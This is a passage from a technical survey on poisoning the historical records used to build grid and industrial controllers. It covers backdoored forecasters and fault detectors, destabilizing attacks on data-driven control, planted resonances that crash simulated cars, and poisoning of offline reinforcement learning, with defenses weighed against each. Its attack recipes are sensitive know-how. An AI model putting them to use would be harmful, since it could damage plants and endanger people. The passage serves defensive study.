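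$$\tilde x_{k+1}-A\tilde x_k-Bu_k=c_{k+1}-Ac_k$$

If the right-hand side is zero throughout, the fit still recovers the true $A$ and $B$. A constant $c$ adds only a constant, which a fit with an intercept absorbs, as with the fixed offset at the Berkshire plant, where the slope came out right. The learned dynamics are wrong when the error varies with the state or the control action.

Suppose switching in a bank of capacitors raises the voltage at a bus by 2%, and false data hide half the rise in every reading that depends on that voltage. Each set of readings is consistent and passes the residual test. A program trained on the records will estimate that the capacitors raise the voltage by 1%, and a controller that uses this estimate will tend to switch in twice as many capacitors as necessary.

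So false data that corrupt a model of the dynamics must contradict the true dynamics. An engineer who knew $A$ and $B$ could find the contradiction, but engineers learn the model from the records because they don't know $A$ and $B$.

Extra meters help the designer less than the operator for a similar reason. In the three-meter example, suppose someone has raised every stored value of the third meter by 10%. At $x=0.5$ the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. An operator who knows that $H=(1,1,2)^\top$ gets an estimate of 0.533 and a residual of length 0.058, above the threshold of 0.049. A designer who has only the records sees three signals that stay in an exact ratio of 1 to 1 to 2.2 throughout, and could reasonably conclude that the second line carries a little more power.

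Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that nobody can detect arbitrary poisoning with certainty from the data alone. They explain that redundant sensors can expose an attack when the designer knows how the sensors relate to the state, but give no guarantee when that relation is unknown. In practice, designers usually know something about it. For example, someone who knows that the second line has half the reactance of the first can check the ratio, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset.

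Direct data-driven control also removes an opportunity for such a check, because it designs the controller without first fitting a model. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that fitting a model gives engineers a natural point at which to validate the data and notice inconsistencies.

Several reasons to doubt that the live attack is practical apply less when someone rewrites stored records instead. The grid's layout on a day last year is fixed, so a moving target defense cannot change it. An attacker with one account that can write to the historian may not need to visit ten protected meters. Xiao and Weng note that outside analytics platforms increasingly process grid measurements, which adds places where someone could copy or alter them. Operators who might have found a reading odd at the time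 are unlikely to look at it again.

The test for residuals that are too small is also less reliable on historian exports, because compression and interpolation may have made a genuine record as unnaturally clean as a synthetic one.

### Poisoned training data in grid models

Most of the recent experiments poison predictors rather than controllers. Two studies of load forecasting and one of fault detection end with a prediction. A study of voltage control poisons a forecaster, and an intact optimizer then turns the forecasts into control settings. The study that comes closest to a poisoned controller poisons a model that chooses generator outputs directly. All the attacks are simulated.

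**Load forecasting (predictors only).** *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) uses a standard regression that predicts electricity demand from past demand records. The simulated attacker raises a randomly chosen share $k$ of the historical values by a fraction $p$ to make the regression overestimate demand. For a linear fit with many records, forecasts should rise by about $kp$ on average, so raising 30% of the values by 20% would make forecasts about 6% too high. A utility might then buy or generate power it does not need.

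*Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection* (Tayseer, Talaat and colleagues, 2025) used five months of real readings from 2,089 smart meters in Egypt and applied simulated scaling, ramping and random attacks to half of the dataset. Its anomaly filter classified 99.3% of the data correctly and missed none of the altered cases. These alterations are fairly crude, so the result gives little indication of whether the filter would catch false data fitted to a customer's normal pattern of use.

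Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a fault-detection model, which makes predictions but does not control the grid. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that stays inactive until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input. The model uses simulated data from a 123-bus distribution grid to detect and locate voltages that are too high or too low. After poisoning, it output "no fault" when a real fault came with the trigger.

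The attack worked with 10% of the training samples poisoned, and worked better with more. The poisoned model was right 84% of the time on clean data, compared with 87% for a clean model. An owner with no clean model for comparison would probably not notice the three-point loss. The attacker in this study is strong, though, and can both take part in training and alter the live inputs later.

**Voltage control and scheduling (poisoned predictor, intact optimizer).** In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor called GridTroj in a model that forecasts local solar and wind power for the next day. An optimizer uses the forecast to plan control settings, and the researchers then computed what those settings would do under the true conditions. They ran 200 scenarios for each combination of three control tasks and four simulated grids with 13 to 123 buses.

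In the voltage-control task, the optimizer sets transformers and capacitors to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value and to limit losses. On average, 0.124% of voltages fell outside the limits with forecasts from a clean model, compared with 0.795% when the backdoor was active. The shortfall from the best possible result, as a fraction of that result, rose from 0.110 to 0.873. In the other two tasks, which also schedule batteries and power purchases, the shortfall rose from 0.013 to 0.185 and from 0.031 to 0.278.

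The size of the forecast error was a poor guide to the damage. Two older backdoor methods, which aim only to produce a chosen false forecast, did less harm to the grid per unit of error than GridTroj. In one 33-bus example, GridTroj made the model overestimate solar power. The transformer and capacitor settings did not change, but the batteries held too little charge by evening, electric cars had their charging cut or interrupted, and the grid bought power at peak prices. If the grid could not reduce car charging in real time, the solver found no workable schedule.

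The backdoor was also hard to detect. On clean inputs, the poisoned 33-bus model had a mean squared forecast error of 0.050, compared with 0.046 without poisoning. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did about as well as chance at finding the poisoned data. The older methods sometimes produced solar power at night, or wind power that did not match the wind speed, but GridTroj avoided almost all such contradictions. As with $a=Hc$, the false data are hard to detect because they satisfy the relations that a defender would check. But the attacker also has to get the trigger into the live inputs, so cleaning the training data and guarding the live data would each block part of the attack.

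**Generator dispatch (poisoned decision-maker).** Grid operators regularly solve an optimization problem to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading any line. Neural networks can approximate the answer much faster. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned the training data of three such networks. They used 200 simulated samples from a 200-bus grid and changed the recorded demands by up to 75%.

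The networks differ in how they treat the grid's physical limits. The penalty method only discourages violations during training. DC3 takes a limited number of steps to correct each answer. LOOP-LC converts every answer into one that satisfies the limits.

| Design | Cost gap, clean data | Cost gap, poisoned | Distance from physical limits, clean data | Distance from physical limits, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
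| Penalty method | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

The cost gap is the average error relative to the true optimum, so 2.204 means an error of about 220%. DC3 was the most accurate of the three on clean data and the least accurate on poisoned data. LOOP-LC's error nearly tripled, but it never produced an answer outside the limits. A rule that holds regardless of the training data can evidently prevent some of the worst outcomes, even if it does not keep costs low.

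The 75% bound favors the attacker. Agah and colleagues argue that operators would not notice changes of that size because most of the values in their dataset are small, but a real demand record that dropped by three quarters would probably attract attention. If the stored rows also contain the generators' outputs, anyone could total supply and demand in each row and see that they no longer match. The attacker also knew the dataset and roughly how the networks were built. These results are more useful for comparing the three designs than for predicting what a careful attacker could achieve.

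Researchers do train closed-loop voltage controllers on fixed records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025) uses datasets of 200,000 recorded steps each, from controllers of different quality, including a near-optimal one and a poor one. A closed-loop controller changes the voltages it will read at the next step, so errors can grow from step to step until the system is unstable. In the poisoned models above, one bad output did not make the next one worse, because the solar forecaster did not affect sunlight and the dispatch network did not affect demand.

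## How much false data makes a controller designed from logs unstable?

The spectral radius of a linear plant's closed loop determines whether errors die out or grow, so one can calculate how false the records must be to make the plant unstable.

### A tank with one number to get right

Let $x(k)$ be how far a tank's level is from its target at step $k$, and let $u(k)$ be the change in level that the control valve causes during that step:

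$$x(k+1)=0.9\,x(k)+u(k)$$

If nobody touches the valve, the deviation shrinks by 10% each step. An engineer who wants the deviation to halve each step picks the rule $u=-0.4x$, because $0.9-0.4=0.5$. Any rule $u=Kx$ with $K$ between −1.9 and 0.1 keeps the tank stable, since $0.9+K$ only has to lie between −1 and 1.

This design has a wide margin. Suppose the records show only a fraction $\beta$ of the valve's true effect. The engineer compensates with $K=-0.4/\beta$, and the tank becomes unstable once $\beta$ falls to about 0.21. A faster design, meant to remove the whole deviation in one step, tolerates less error in the records. It uses $K=-0.9/\beta$, and the tank becomes unstable once $\beta$ falls to about 0.47.

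### A shift that no design survives

Digge and colleagues considered a plant $x(k+1)=Ax(k)+Bu(k)$ whose records are falsified to look like those of a plant with $A+\delta I$ in place of $A$, for some number $\delta$. They proved that if $|\delta|$ is at least 2, every $K$ that stabilizes the apparent plant makes the real one unstable.

The proof takes a few lines. The engineer chooses $K$ so that every eigenvalue $\tilde\lambda$ of the apparent closed loop, $A+\delta I+BK$, has a magnitude below 1. The real closed loop is $A+BK$, which is the same matrix minus $\delta I$. Subtracting $\delta I$ moves every eigenvalue by exactly $\delta$, so the real ones are $\lambda=\tilde\lambda-\delta$, and

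$$|\lambda|\;\ge\;|\delta|-|\tilde\lambda|\;>\;|\delta|-1\;\ge\;1$$

All the real eigenvalues lie outside the unit circle, though a single one would have been enough.

In the tank, $\delta=2$ makes the coefficient of 0.9 appear to be 2.9. The engineer still wants a coefficient of 0.5 under control, so she picks $u=-2.4x$. The actual coefficient under control is $0.9-2.4=-1.5$, so a level 10 cm too high is 15 cm too low one step later and 22.5 cm too high the step after that. By the tenth step the equation gives a deviation of almost 6 m, and a real tank would have overflowed or run dry.

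The tank also shows why the threshold is 2. At $\delta=2$, gains between −3.9 and −1.9 stabilize the apparent plant and gains between −1.9 and 0.1 stabilize the real one, so no gain stabilizes both. At $\delta=1.5$, gains between −1.9 and −1.4 stabilize both, and Digge and colleagues proved that some design always does when $|\delta|$ is below 2. But the engineer has no reason to pick such a design. An engineer who aims for 0.5 gets an unstable tank from any $\delta$ of 1.5 or more, so an attack below the threshold can still succeed, although success is no longer guaranteed.

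The theorem is strong because the attacker doesn't need to know $A$, $B$ or the design method, only that the engineer will look for a stable controller. The attacker also doesn't need to alter the recorded control actions, where the engineer, who chose them, could notice a change. The researchers simulated a batch reactor with four states and two inputs, and designed a controller from 15 recorded steps. The design program reported that the controller was stable, but the simulated reactor diverged under it. The reactor also diverged when they added random measurement noise of up to 0.05 to the data, though heavier noise required a larger $\delta$.

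### Would an engineer notice?

A shift this large means altering each recorded outcome by at least twice the state that preceded it. Changes of that size leave traces.

The simpler of the two versions that Digge and colleagues describe alters the state at the end of each step but not the state at the start. In an unbroken log, the end state of one step is the same reading as the start state of the next, so anyone who still has the log in sequence can compare the two and find that they disagree. This comparison is impossible if the export kept only separate one-step transitions in shuffled order.

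Their other version produces a consistent trajectory, but the falsified values grow as fast as the unstable plant they imitate. At a factor of 2.9 per step, a 1 mm deviation in the example tank reaches about 8.6 km after 15 steps with the valve left alone. A negative shift is much harder to notice. With $\delta=-2$, the tank's factor of 0.9 appears as −1.1, and the same deviation grows to only about 4 mm, switching sign at every step.

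The inequality in the proof also gives a test for false data, although Digge and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Suppose engineers know that the plant is stable without control, as the example tank is. Every eigenvalue of $A$ then has a magnitude below 1, so every eigenvalue of $A+\delta I$ has a magnitude above $|\delta|-1$. If the shift is large enough to defeat every design, $|\delta|-1$ is at least 1, so the plant appears unstable in the records. Without noise, engineers can therefore always detect such a shift by fitting a model to the records and checking whether the model is stable.

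Direct data-driven design doesn't otherwise require fitting a model, so the test adds a step, but only a single least-squares calculation. Noise makes the test less reliable. An apparent value of −1.1 might come out of a noisy fit as −0.98, so the test would miss it. The test also doesn't work for plants that really are unstable without control, such as the simulated batch reactor. Passing it is only weak evidence that the data are clean, because smaller falsifications need not make the apparent plant unstable, and some poisoning even leaves an anomaly score unchanged.

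### Smaller changes against a known design

An attacker who knows how the engineer will design the controller can manage with far smaller changes. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, gave this problem the form that later work has used, with one optimization inside another:

$$\max_{\tilde u,\,\tilde y}\;\mathcal A\big(K(\tilde u,\tilde y)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad K(\tilde u,\tilde y)=\arg\min_K\mathcal L(\tilde u,\tilde y,K)$$

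$$\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert\le\varepsilon_u\lVert u\rVert,\qquad \lVert\tilde y-y\rVert\le\varepsilon_y\lVert y\rVert$$

In the inner problem, the engineer designs a controller as usual, choosing the $K$ that minimizes a loss $\mathcal L$ on the recorded inputs and outputs, which the attacker has falsified. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the false records $\tilde u$ and $\tilde y$ to maximize the damage $\mathcal A$, while the limits $\varepsilon_u$ and $\varepsilon_y$ keep them close to the true signals $u$ and $y$. The outer problem is hard to solve exactly, so the researchers looked for effective attacks rather than the most damaging one, and their results may understate the damage an attacker could do.

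They tested a method called virtual reference feedback tuning. The engineer specifies how the closed loop should behave, works out which target signal would have led an ideal loop to produce the recorded outputs, and fits a controller that would have responded to it with the recorded inputs. The plant was a simulated flexible transmission, with 512 data points per run. With randomly varying inputs, the share of unstable closed loops in 512 runs was:

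| Change to the inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise amounting to 20% of the input did little harm. The attacks worked because they exploited the plant's dynamics.

When the recorded input was one short pulse, the share of unstable loops peaked at 47.1%, with a 20% change to the inputs and a 1% change to the outputs, but oddly fell to 1.6% as the output changes grew. The simulated attacker was trying to increase the engineer's loss, and a controller can have a very large loss without being unstable.

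Theory and experiment also seem to disagree on whether more informative data help protect the controller. Russo and Proutiere proved a bound on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters, and the bound is tighter when the inputs vary more. Yet in experiments, randomly varying inputs led to the highest rates of instability. Russo and Proutiere left open whether informative data may help the attacker.

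Almost no loop became unstable when the inputs were left alone, so the researchers recommend strict integrity checks on recorded inputs. This is practical because a plant may hold a second record of its commands in the control system, but it doesn't carry over to every design method. Digge and colleagues, for example, change only the states. In Russo and Proutiere's own preliminary tests of direct data-driven control on the batch reactor, output changes limited to 0.001 could destabilize the loop. Changing only the inputs could also destabilize it. The loop became unstable at smaller changes with 50 data points than with 15. More data average out random noise, but they also give an attacker who can alter all of the data more values to change.

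### How small can the changes be?

In *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, Sasahara (2025) simulated an attacker who tries to increase the spectral radius directly. The engineer in the study designs a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) directly from the recorded data. An LQR is a standard controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort.

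One of his six test systems is a linearized model of three connected tanks, a typical process-control problem. Without control it is stable, with eigenvalues of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90. A controller designed from clean data brings all three close to zero. When the data were altered by at most 0.5% of their amplitude, the largest eigenvalue of the controlled system was 1.0016. The altered signals looked the same as the originals in a plot.

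The instability is very slow because the search stopped as soon as the system became unstable. At the model's time step of 0.1 seconds, a deviation takes about 43 seconds to double. Operators who recognized that the controller was causing the drift would have time to switch it off.

Such small changes are enough because they all push in the same direction. For small changes $\Delta_i$ to the recorded numbers, the spectral radius moves by roughly

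$$\Delta\rho\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is its sensitivity to the $i$-th number. Random changes partly cancel in this sum, and coordinated ones add up. If 100 numbers are equally influential, coordinated changes of a given maximum size have about 17 times the typical effect of random ones. Sasahara found that random noise had to be around ten times larger than the coordinated changes to destabilize four of his systems as often, and around a hundred times larger for the other two.

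His attacker knows the plant, the clean dataset and the design method. When the attacker knew the plant but had to prepare the changes on a made-up dataset, the changes usually needed to be 10 to 100 times larger. He suggests keeping training data confidential. That would help, but integrators, analysts and AI vendors may already have had access to a plant's historian data.

The datasets are also tiny and free of noise. A plant with three states and three inputs has 12 recorded steps, whereas the data-center team trained on about 180,000 rows for one room. The 0.5% figure shows that even a strict limit on how far any single value may deviate doesn't guarantee a stable controller, but it doesn't establish a threshold for a real historian.

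### Two defenses and their price

Sasahara's first defense is regularization, which adds a penalty to the design problem. The records usually contain more time samples than direct data-driven control needs, so many different weights $G$ give the same controller on clean data. On altered data, they give different controllers, and the optimizer may choose weights that make the errors look like good performance. The penalty removes this freedom to choose among weights. When it is strong enough, the result is the same as fitting a least-squares model first and designing the controller for it, even though the direct method is meant to avoid that modeling step.

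The second defense guarantees stability for every change up to a chosen size. The table gives the size of the change tested, the attack's success as the engineer increased the regularization a hundredfold, and the running cost of the guaranteed design compared with the ideal one.

| System | Size of change | Attack success, weak to stronger regularization | Cost of guaranteed stability against 0.01% changes |
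|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 0.1% | 100% → 30% | No solution |
| Vehicle suspension | 0.01% | 100% → 0% | 5.62 times |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.1% | 100% → 5% | 1.38 times |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.001% | 100% → 0% | No solution |
| Ball on a beam | 0.1% | 100% → 5% | 1.17 times |
| Three tanks | 1% | 100% → 30% | 1.01 times |

With regularization, control performance was at or near the ideal. On noisy pendulum data, regularization reduced the control cost from 6.22 times the ideal to the ideal. Three in ten attacks on the tanks and the motor still succeeded despite regularization.

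The guarantee is available mainly for small changes to the data, where it is least needed. For the three tanks, guarding against changes of 0.01% adds 1% to the control cost, but at 0.1% the design problem has no solution, and the example attack used 0.5%. Of the six systems, only the ball on a beam had a solution at 0.1%, with a control cost 2.86 times the ideal, and none had a solution at 1%.

### When the controller keeps the records

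The designs above all produce a fixed rule, after which the controller no longer uses the data. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) keeps the records inside the working controller. At every step, it looks for weights $g$ that satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix}U_p\\Y_p\\U_f\\Y_f\end{bmatrix}g=\begin{bmatrix}u_{\text{recent}}\\y_{\text{recent}}\\u_{\text{planned}}\\y_{\text{predicted}}\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrices on the left hold many recorded stretches of inputs $U$ and outputs $Y$, each cut into an earlier part $p$ and a later part $f$. For a linear plant, if a combination of the earlier parts matches what the plant has just done, the same combination of the later parts predicts what it will do next. The controller picks the plan with the best predicted outcome within the plant's limits, carries out the first moves and plans again. With clean, sufficiently varied data from a linear plant, it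 performs as well as a predictive controller that has an exact model.

False outputs in $Y_p$ distort the match with the present, and false outputs in $Y_f$ distort the forecast. Shinohara and colleagues proved that this rules out certain safety guarantees. For example, if an attacker could have altered the stored temperature records, no calculation from that dataset can certify that the controller will respect a temperature limit. The controller may predict a safe temperature while planning an unsafe one. Their controller therefore starts with only protected data. Once the plant's movement has provided enough information, it uses live measurements to rebuild the doubtful records, then returns to controlling all the outputs. This method requires true live measurements and protected signals from which the plant's full state can be determined.

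Despite its title, *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies false data injection in the usual sense. The attacker alters recent live outputs and leaves the stored data alone. In simulations of connected oscillating masses and of a quadrotor, the attack produced a tracking error about ten times as large as random perturbations did. The researchers chose live data partly because stored data normally get more thorough validation. That assumption may well be wrong in a plant whose historian feeds exports straight into a training script.

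### A stable controller with a hidden resonance

Engineers will often catch an unstable controller during commissioning, but a poisoned controller that stays stable is harder to detect. The example tank with a closed-loop value of −1.5 would swing visibly within a few steps, and an operator would switch back to the old controller.

Add an outside disturbance $d(k)$ to the controlled tank, so that $x(k+1)=\lambda x(k)+d(k)$. If the disturbance oscillates at frequency $\omega$, the loop multiplies it by

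$$\frac{1}{|e^{j\omega}-\lambda|}$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit. The honest design has $\lambda=0.5$. It doubles a steady disturbance and shrinks one that alternates at every step to two thirds. Now suppose false records have led the engineer to a design with a true value of $\lambda=-0.95$. This loop is stable too. It cuts a steady disturbance to about half, so an engineer who tested only with steady disturbances would prefer it. But it multiplies an alternating disturbance by 20.

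In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted such resonances through operating data, testing vehicles rather than process plants. The largest factor by which a system multiplies an oscillation at any frequency is its $H_\infty$ norm, which engineers normally try to keep low. The simulated attacker alters the tuning data to make this norm high, while keeping every change small, changing only a chosen share of the data, and leaving the finished controller stable. This creates a backdoor triggered by a physical oscillation at the right frequency. The attacks targeted LQR and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. PID controllers, the most familiar type in industry, respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

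In a cruise control simulation, three cars drive in a line. The attacker's car, in front, speeds up and slows down in a regular cycle. The middle car has a clean controller and passes the cycle on to the last car, which has the poisoned one. In one run at 72 km/h, a cycle of about 11 seconds made the last car brake when it should have sped up, and vice versa. It hit the middle car at a speed difference of 19 km/h, and the attacker was unharmed.

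The researchers ran 140 simulations at three speeds and two following distances. With accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s², every attack on a poisoned controller ended in a crash. With gentler maneuvers of up to 3 m/s², 33% of attacks on poisoned PID controllers and 78% on poisoned LQR controllers did. Clean controllers never crashed. Moderate random variation in the attacker's driving didn't change the number of crashes, so the rhythm didn't have to be exact.

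In the lane-keeping experiment, patches on the road make the car misjudge the center of its lane, first to one side and then to the other. The poisoned PID car crossed the lane line by 62% of its own width, about 1.3 m, and the poisoned LQR car by 43%. Clean cars did not cross the line, because the researchers chose the strongest disturbance that would bring a clean car just to it.

They then repeated a simpler version of the cruise-control test with two small robot cars. With the poisoned controller, the cars crashed in half of the tests with the mildest maneuver and in all tests with the two stronger ones. They did not crash in any test with the clean controller.

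How much data the attacker must alter depends on how large each change may be. For the lane-keeping LQR controller, the peak multiplication was 1.0 without poisoning and rose as follows:

| Largest change, relative to the largest value in the data | 10% of data altered | 50% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

A tool that searches for dangerous driving maneuvers found one crash with the poisoned PID controller and none with the LQR controller, in 30 runs each. At each moment, the tool chooses the action that brings the cars closest to a collision, but building up a resonance requires letting the gap widen for a while first. The tool's failure is therefore little evidence that other tests would fail. An engineer who tried slow oscillations over a range of frequencies would have a good chance of finding the resonant peak.

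Burbano and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to industrial automation. An outsider can trigger it in a car by driving in front of the car, but in a closed plant the trigger would have to enter through the plant's own measurements. Plants also have regular cycles, such as a pump that switches on and off every 90 seconds, and one of these could accidentally excite a planted resonance.

### Can the design keep the resonance out?

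The first defense in *BADControl* is again regularization. The researchers tried penalties of different strengths and reported the lowest peak they reached:

| Controller | Peak multiplication, poisoned | Poisoned, with regularization |
|---|---|---|
| PID, cruise control | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| LQR, cruise control | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| PID, lane keeping | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LQR, lane keeping | 1.9 | 1.0 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 2.5 for the lane-keeping LQR controller, so the last two poisoned values may have been swapped.)

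For PID, the penalty pulls the controller's own settings toward zero. Weaker settings amplify less but also control less, and at zero the controller does nothing. The researchers do not report how much worse control became as the peaks fell. For LQR, the penalty acts on intermediate quantities, and a strong penalty leads to the controller for the least-squares model of the poisoned data. That controller can have a resonance of its own, which would explain why the cruise-control peak did not move. Regularization defeated most of Sasahara's destabilizing attacks, but an engineer who relied on it for that reason could still end up with this backdoor.

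The second defense, which applies only to LQR, limits the peak itself. The engineer assumes that no recorded value is off by more than some $\varepsilon$, and looks for the best controller whose peak stays below the limit for every plant that could have produced the records. This imposes infinitely many conditions, but the matrix S-lemma, a theorem from control theory, reduces them to one that standard software can handle. In the cruise-control test, this defense removed the resonance and kept the controller's response very close to that of the clean design. The researchers also report several simulations in which the attacker could no longer cause a crash.

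They give no figure for the loss in control quality, and the upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover the attacker's changes. Sasahara's guaranteed design depends on the same kind of assumption, and it often produced no controller at the larger values of $\varepsilon$.

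## What does poisoned data do to offline reinforcement learning and to controllers that imitate operators?

An engineer who designs a linear controller can calculate how false the records must be before the plant becomes unstable. Researchers can rarely do this for a neural network trained on logs, so they mostly train one on falsified data, run it and measure how much worse it performs. The same share of false data can cause anything from almost no damage to near-total failure, depending on which records are false.

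### How a false record changes the value of an action

Offline reinforcement learning breaks a plant's history into records with four entries: the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. From these, many methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The estimate should satisfy the Bellman equation:

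$$Q(s,a)=\text{average of }\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\big]\text{ over all records of }(s,a)$$

A false reward changes the right-hand side directly. A false next state makes it use the value of a situation the plant never reached. If the state or action is false, the right-hand side may be correct, but the program assigns it to the wrong situation or move.

Suppose a reactor can be cold, warm or hot, and a hot reactor is worth 10 because production can begin. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, heating a warm reactor slowly is worth 9, while heating it fast trips the safety system and is worth 0. Starting up a cold reactor is worth 8.1, so waiting for a repair, which is worth 8.5, is better. The records contain a single attempt at fast heating. Someone changes its next state from "tripped" to "hot" and adds a reward of 1 for the time saved.

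| Choice | Value from true records | Value after one false record |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reactor: heat slowly | 9 | 9 |
| Warm reactor: heat fast | 0 | 10 |
| Cold reactor: start now | 8.1 | 9 |
| Cold reactor: wait for the repair | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The controller now heats a warm reactor too fast. It also starts up too early, although every record of the cold reactor is true. If the history held four more correctly recorded attempts at fast heating, the average would be 2 instead of 10, and the false data would not change either decision.

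The error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step backward. Controllers for slow processes need a longer horizon, and therefore a $\gamma$ closer to 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ and one record every five minutes, 89% of the error remains one hour back and about 6% remains one day back. A false reward causes a larger error if the plant can hold the rewarded condition indefinitely, because the program counts the reward again at every future step. A false bonus of 0.1 per step adds 1 to the value at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.99$.

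Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) proved in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* that an attacker who edits only the rewards can teach the learner any policy, provided the system has finitely many states and actions and the records contain every combination of them. Their proof starts with values that make the desired action the best one in every state, then uses the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards that produce those values.

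They also attacked a controller for a simulated vehicle, which learned from 400 records how the vehicle moves and what to aim for. Changing the rewards by 0.6% of their overall size made the controller drive the vehicle to a point one unit away from its proper destination. The controller responded to errors in position and speed practically as before, and only a constant offset had changed. The loop was therefore as stable as the clean one, so checking its spectral radius would not have revealed the attack.

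The simulated attacker knew the whole dataset and the learning method, and could change the rewards. In some plants, engineers calculate the rewards from plant readings, as the data-center team did. An attacker who can write only to the historian would then have to falsify those readings, which might contradict other readings. Someone who can edit the script that calculates the rewards doesn't need to falsify any readings.

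### What the records leave out

In the reactor example, one false record was enough because the plant had tried fast heating only once. Coverage describes how well the records represent the situations and actions that the new controller will meet. A learner can judge only what the records contain, and must guess the rest. One measure of coverage is the worst-case ratio

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

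where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the new policy $\pi$ would be in state $s$ and take action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the records show it. The known upper limit on the error in the learned values grows in proportion to $C$.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to sequences of actions. If a policy takes each of five actions twice as often as the operators did, it will carry out the whole sequence $2^5=32$ times as often. Coverage that looks adequate for single steps can therefore be poor for a sequence. The theory gives only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that long sequences go wrong.

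Their attack finds the rarest patterns of behavior in the dataset and alters those records slightly so that they resemble common patterns. In driving data, for example, long straight stretches outnumber turns, but a car that has not learned to turn will crash. The researchers altered 1% of the data and limited the size of each change to 5%. They tested three simulated walking or running robots and a driving simulator called Carla.

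They trained four kinds of controller. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that are absent from the records. BCQ and BEAR keep the controller close to recorded actions in other ways, and behavior cloning simply copies them. The table shows how much of its reward each controller lost:

| Method | Walker2D | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 86% | 88% | 87% | 68% |
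| BEAR | 91% | 90% | 88% | 71% |
| BCQ | 84% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| Behavior cloning | 86% | 89% | 87% | 67% |

The average loss is 83%. The paper's headline figure of 90% applies to an attacker who first trains a controller on the clean data and uses that controller's internal features to sort the records. An attacker who could see and alter only one continuous 1% of the dataset reduced the CQL controller's reward on Walker2D by 70%.

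Random errors do far less damage. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) corrupted 20% to 100% of the recorded runs of simulated robots, mostly with random noise. Plain behavior cloning lost about 0.8% of its performance for each 1% of runs corrupted. If the same rate applies below 20%, randomly corrupting 1% of runs would reduce performance by less than 1%, compared with the 67% to 89% that Zhou and colleagues measured for the same method.

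The 5% limit can be looser than it sounds because it is relative to the largest number in each row. If a row contained a pressure of 1,000 and a level of 2, the rule would allow the level to change by 50. Rescaling all signals to a common range, as the data-center team did with temperatures, would mostly prevent such disproportionate changes. Zhou and colleagues also found that deleting the rare sequences did less damage than altering them, so lost coverage can't explain all of the harm. Some of it must come from what the controller learns from the altered records.

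### Which records carry the most weight?

Rare records often also surprise the learner. The usual measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for a single record:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Training works by shrinking these gaps, so a record with a large $\delta$ pulls harder on the network's parameters. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this to ask how an attacker with a fixed budget should divide it among records. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the size of the change to record $i$, the problem is

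$$\max\sum_i|\delta_i|\,\varepsilon_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2\le B$$

The solution makes each $\varepsilon_i$ proportional to $|\delta_i|$. A record that is ten times as surprising gets a change ten times as large, and most records barely change. The formula leaves out other influences on training, such as how strongly the network's output depends on its parameters in each state, so it is a rule of thumb for real networks.

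The researchers give results for Walker2D. They divided the budget in seven ways and tested CQL, BCQ, BEAR and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never needs to evaluate actions missing from the records.

| Method | Score on clean data | Lowest score after poisoning | Loss across the seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 681 | 28–82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 522 | 20–83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 411 | 20–85% |
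| IQL | 1,779 | 1,197 | 14–33% |

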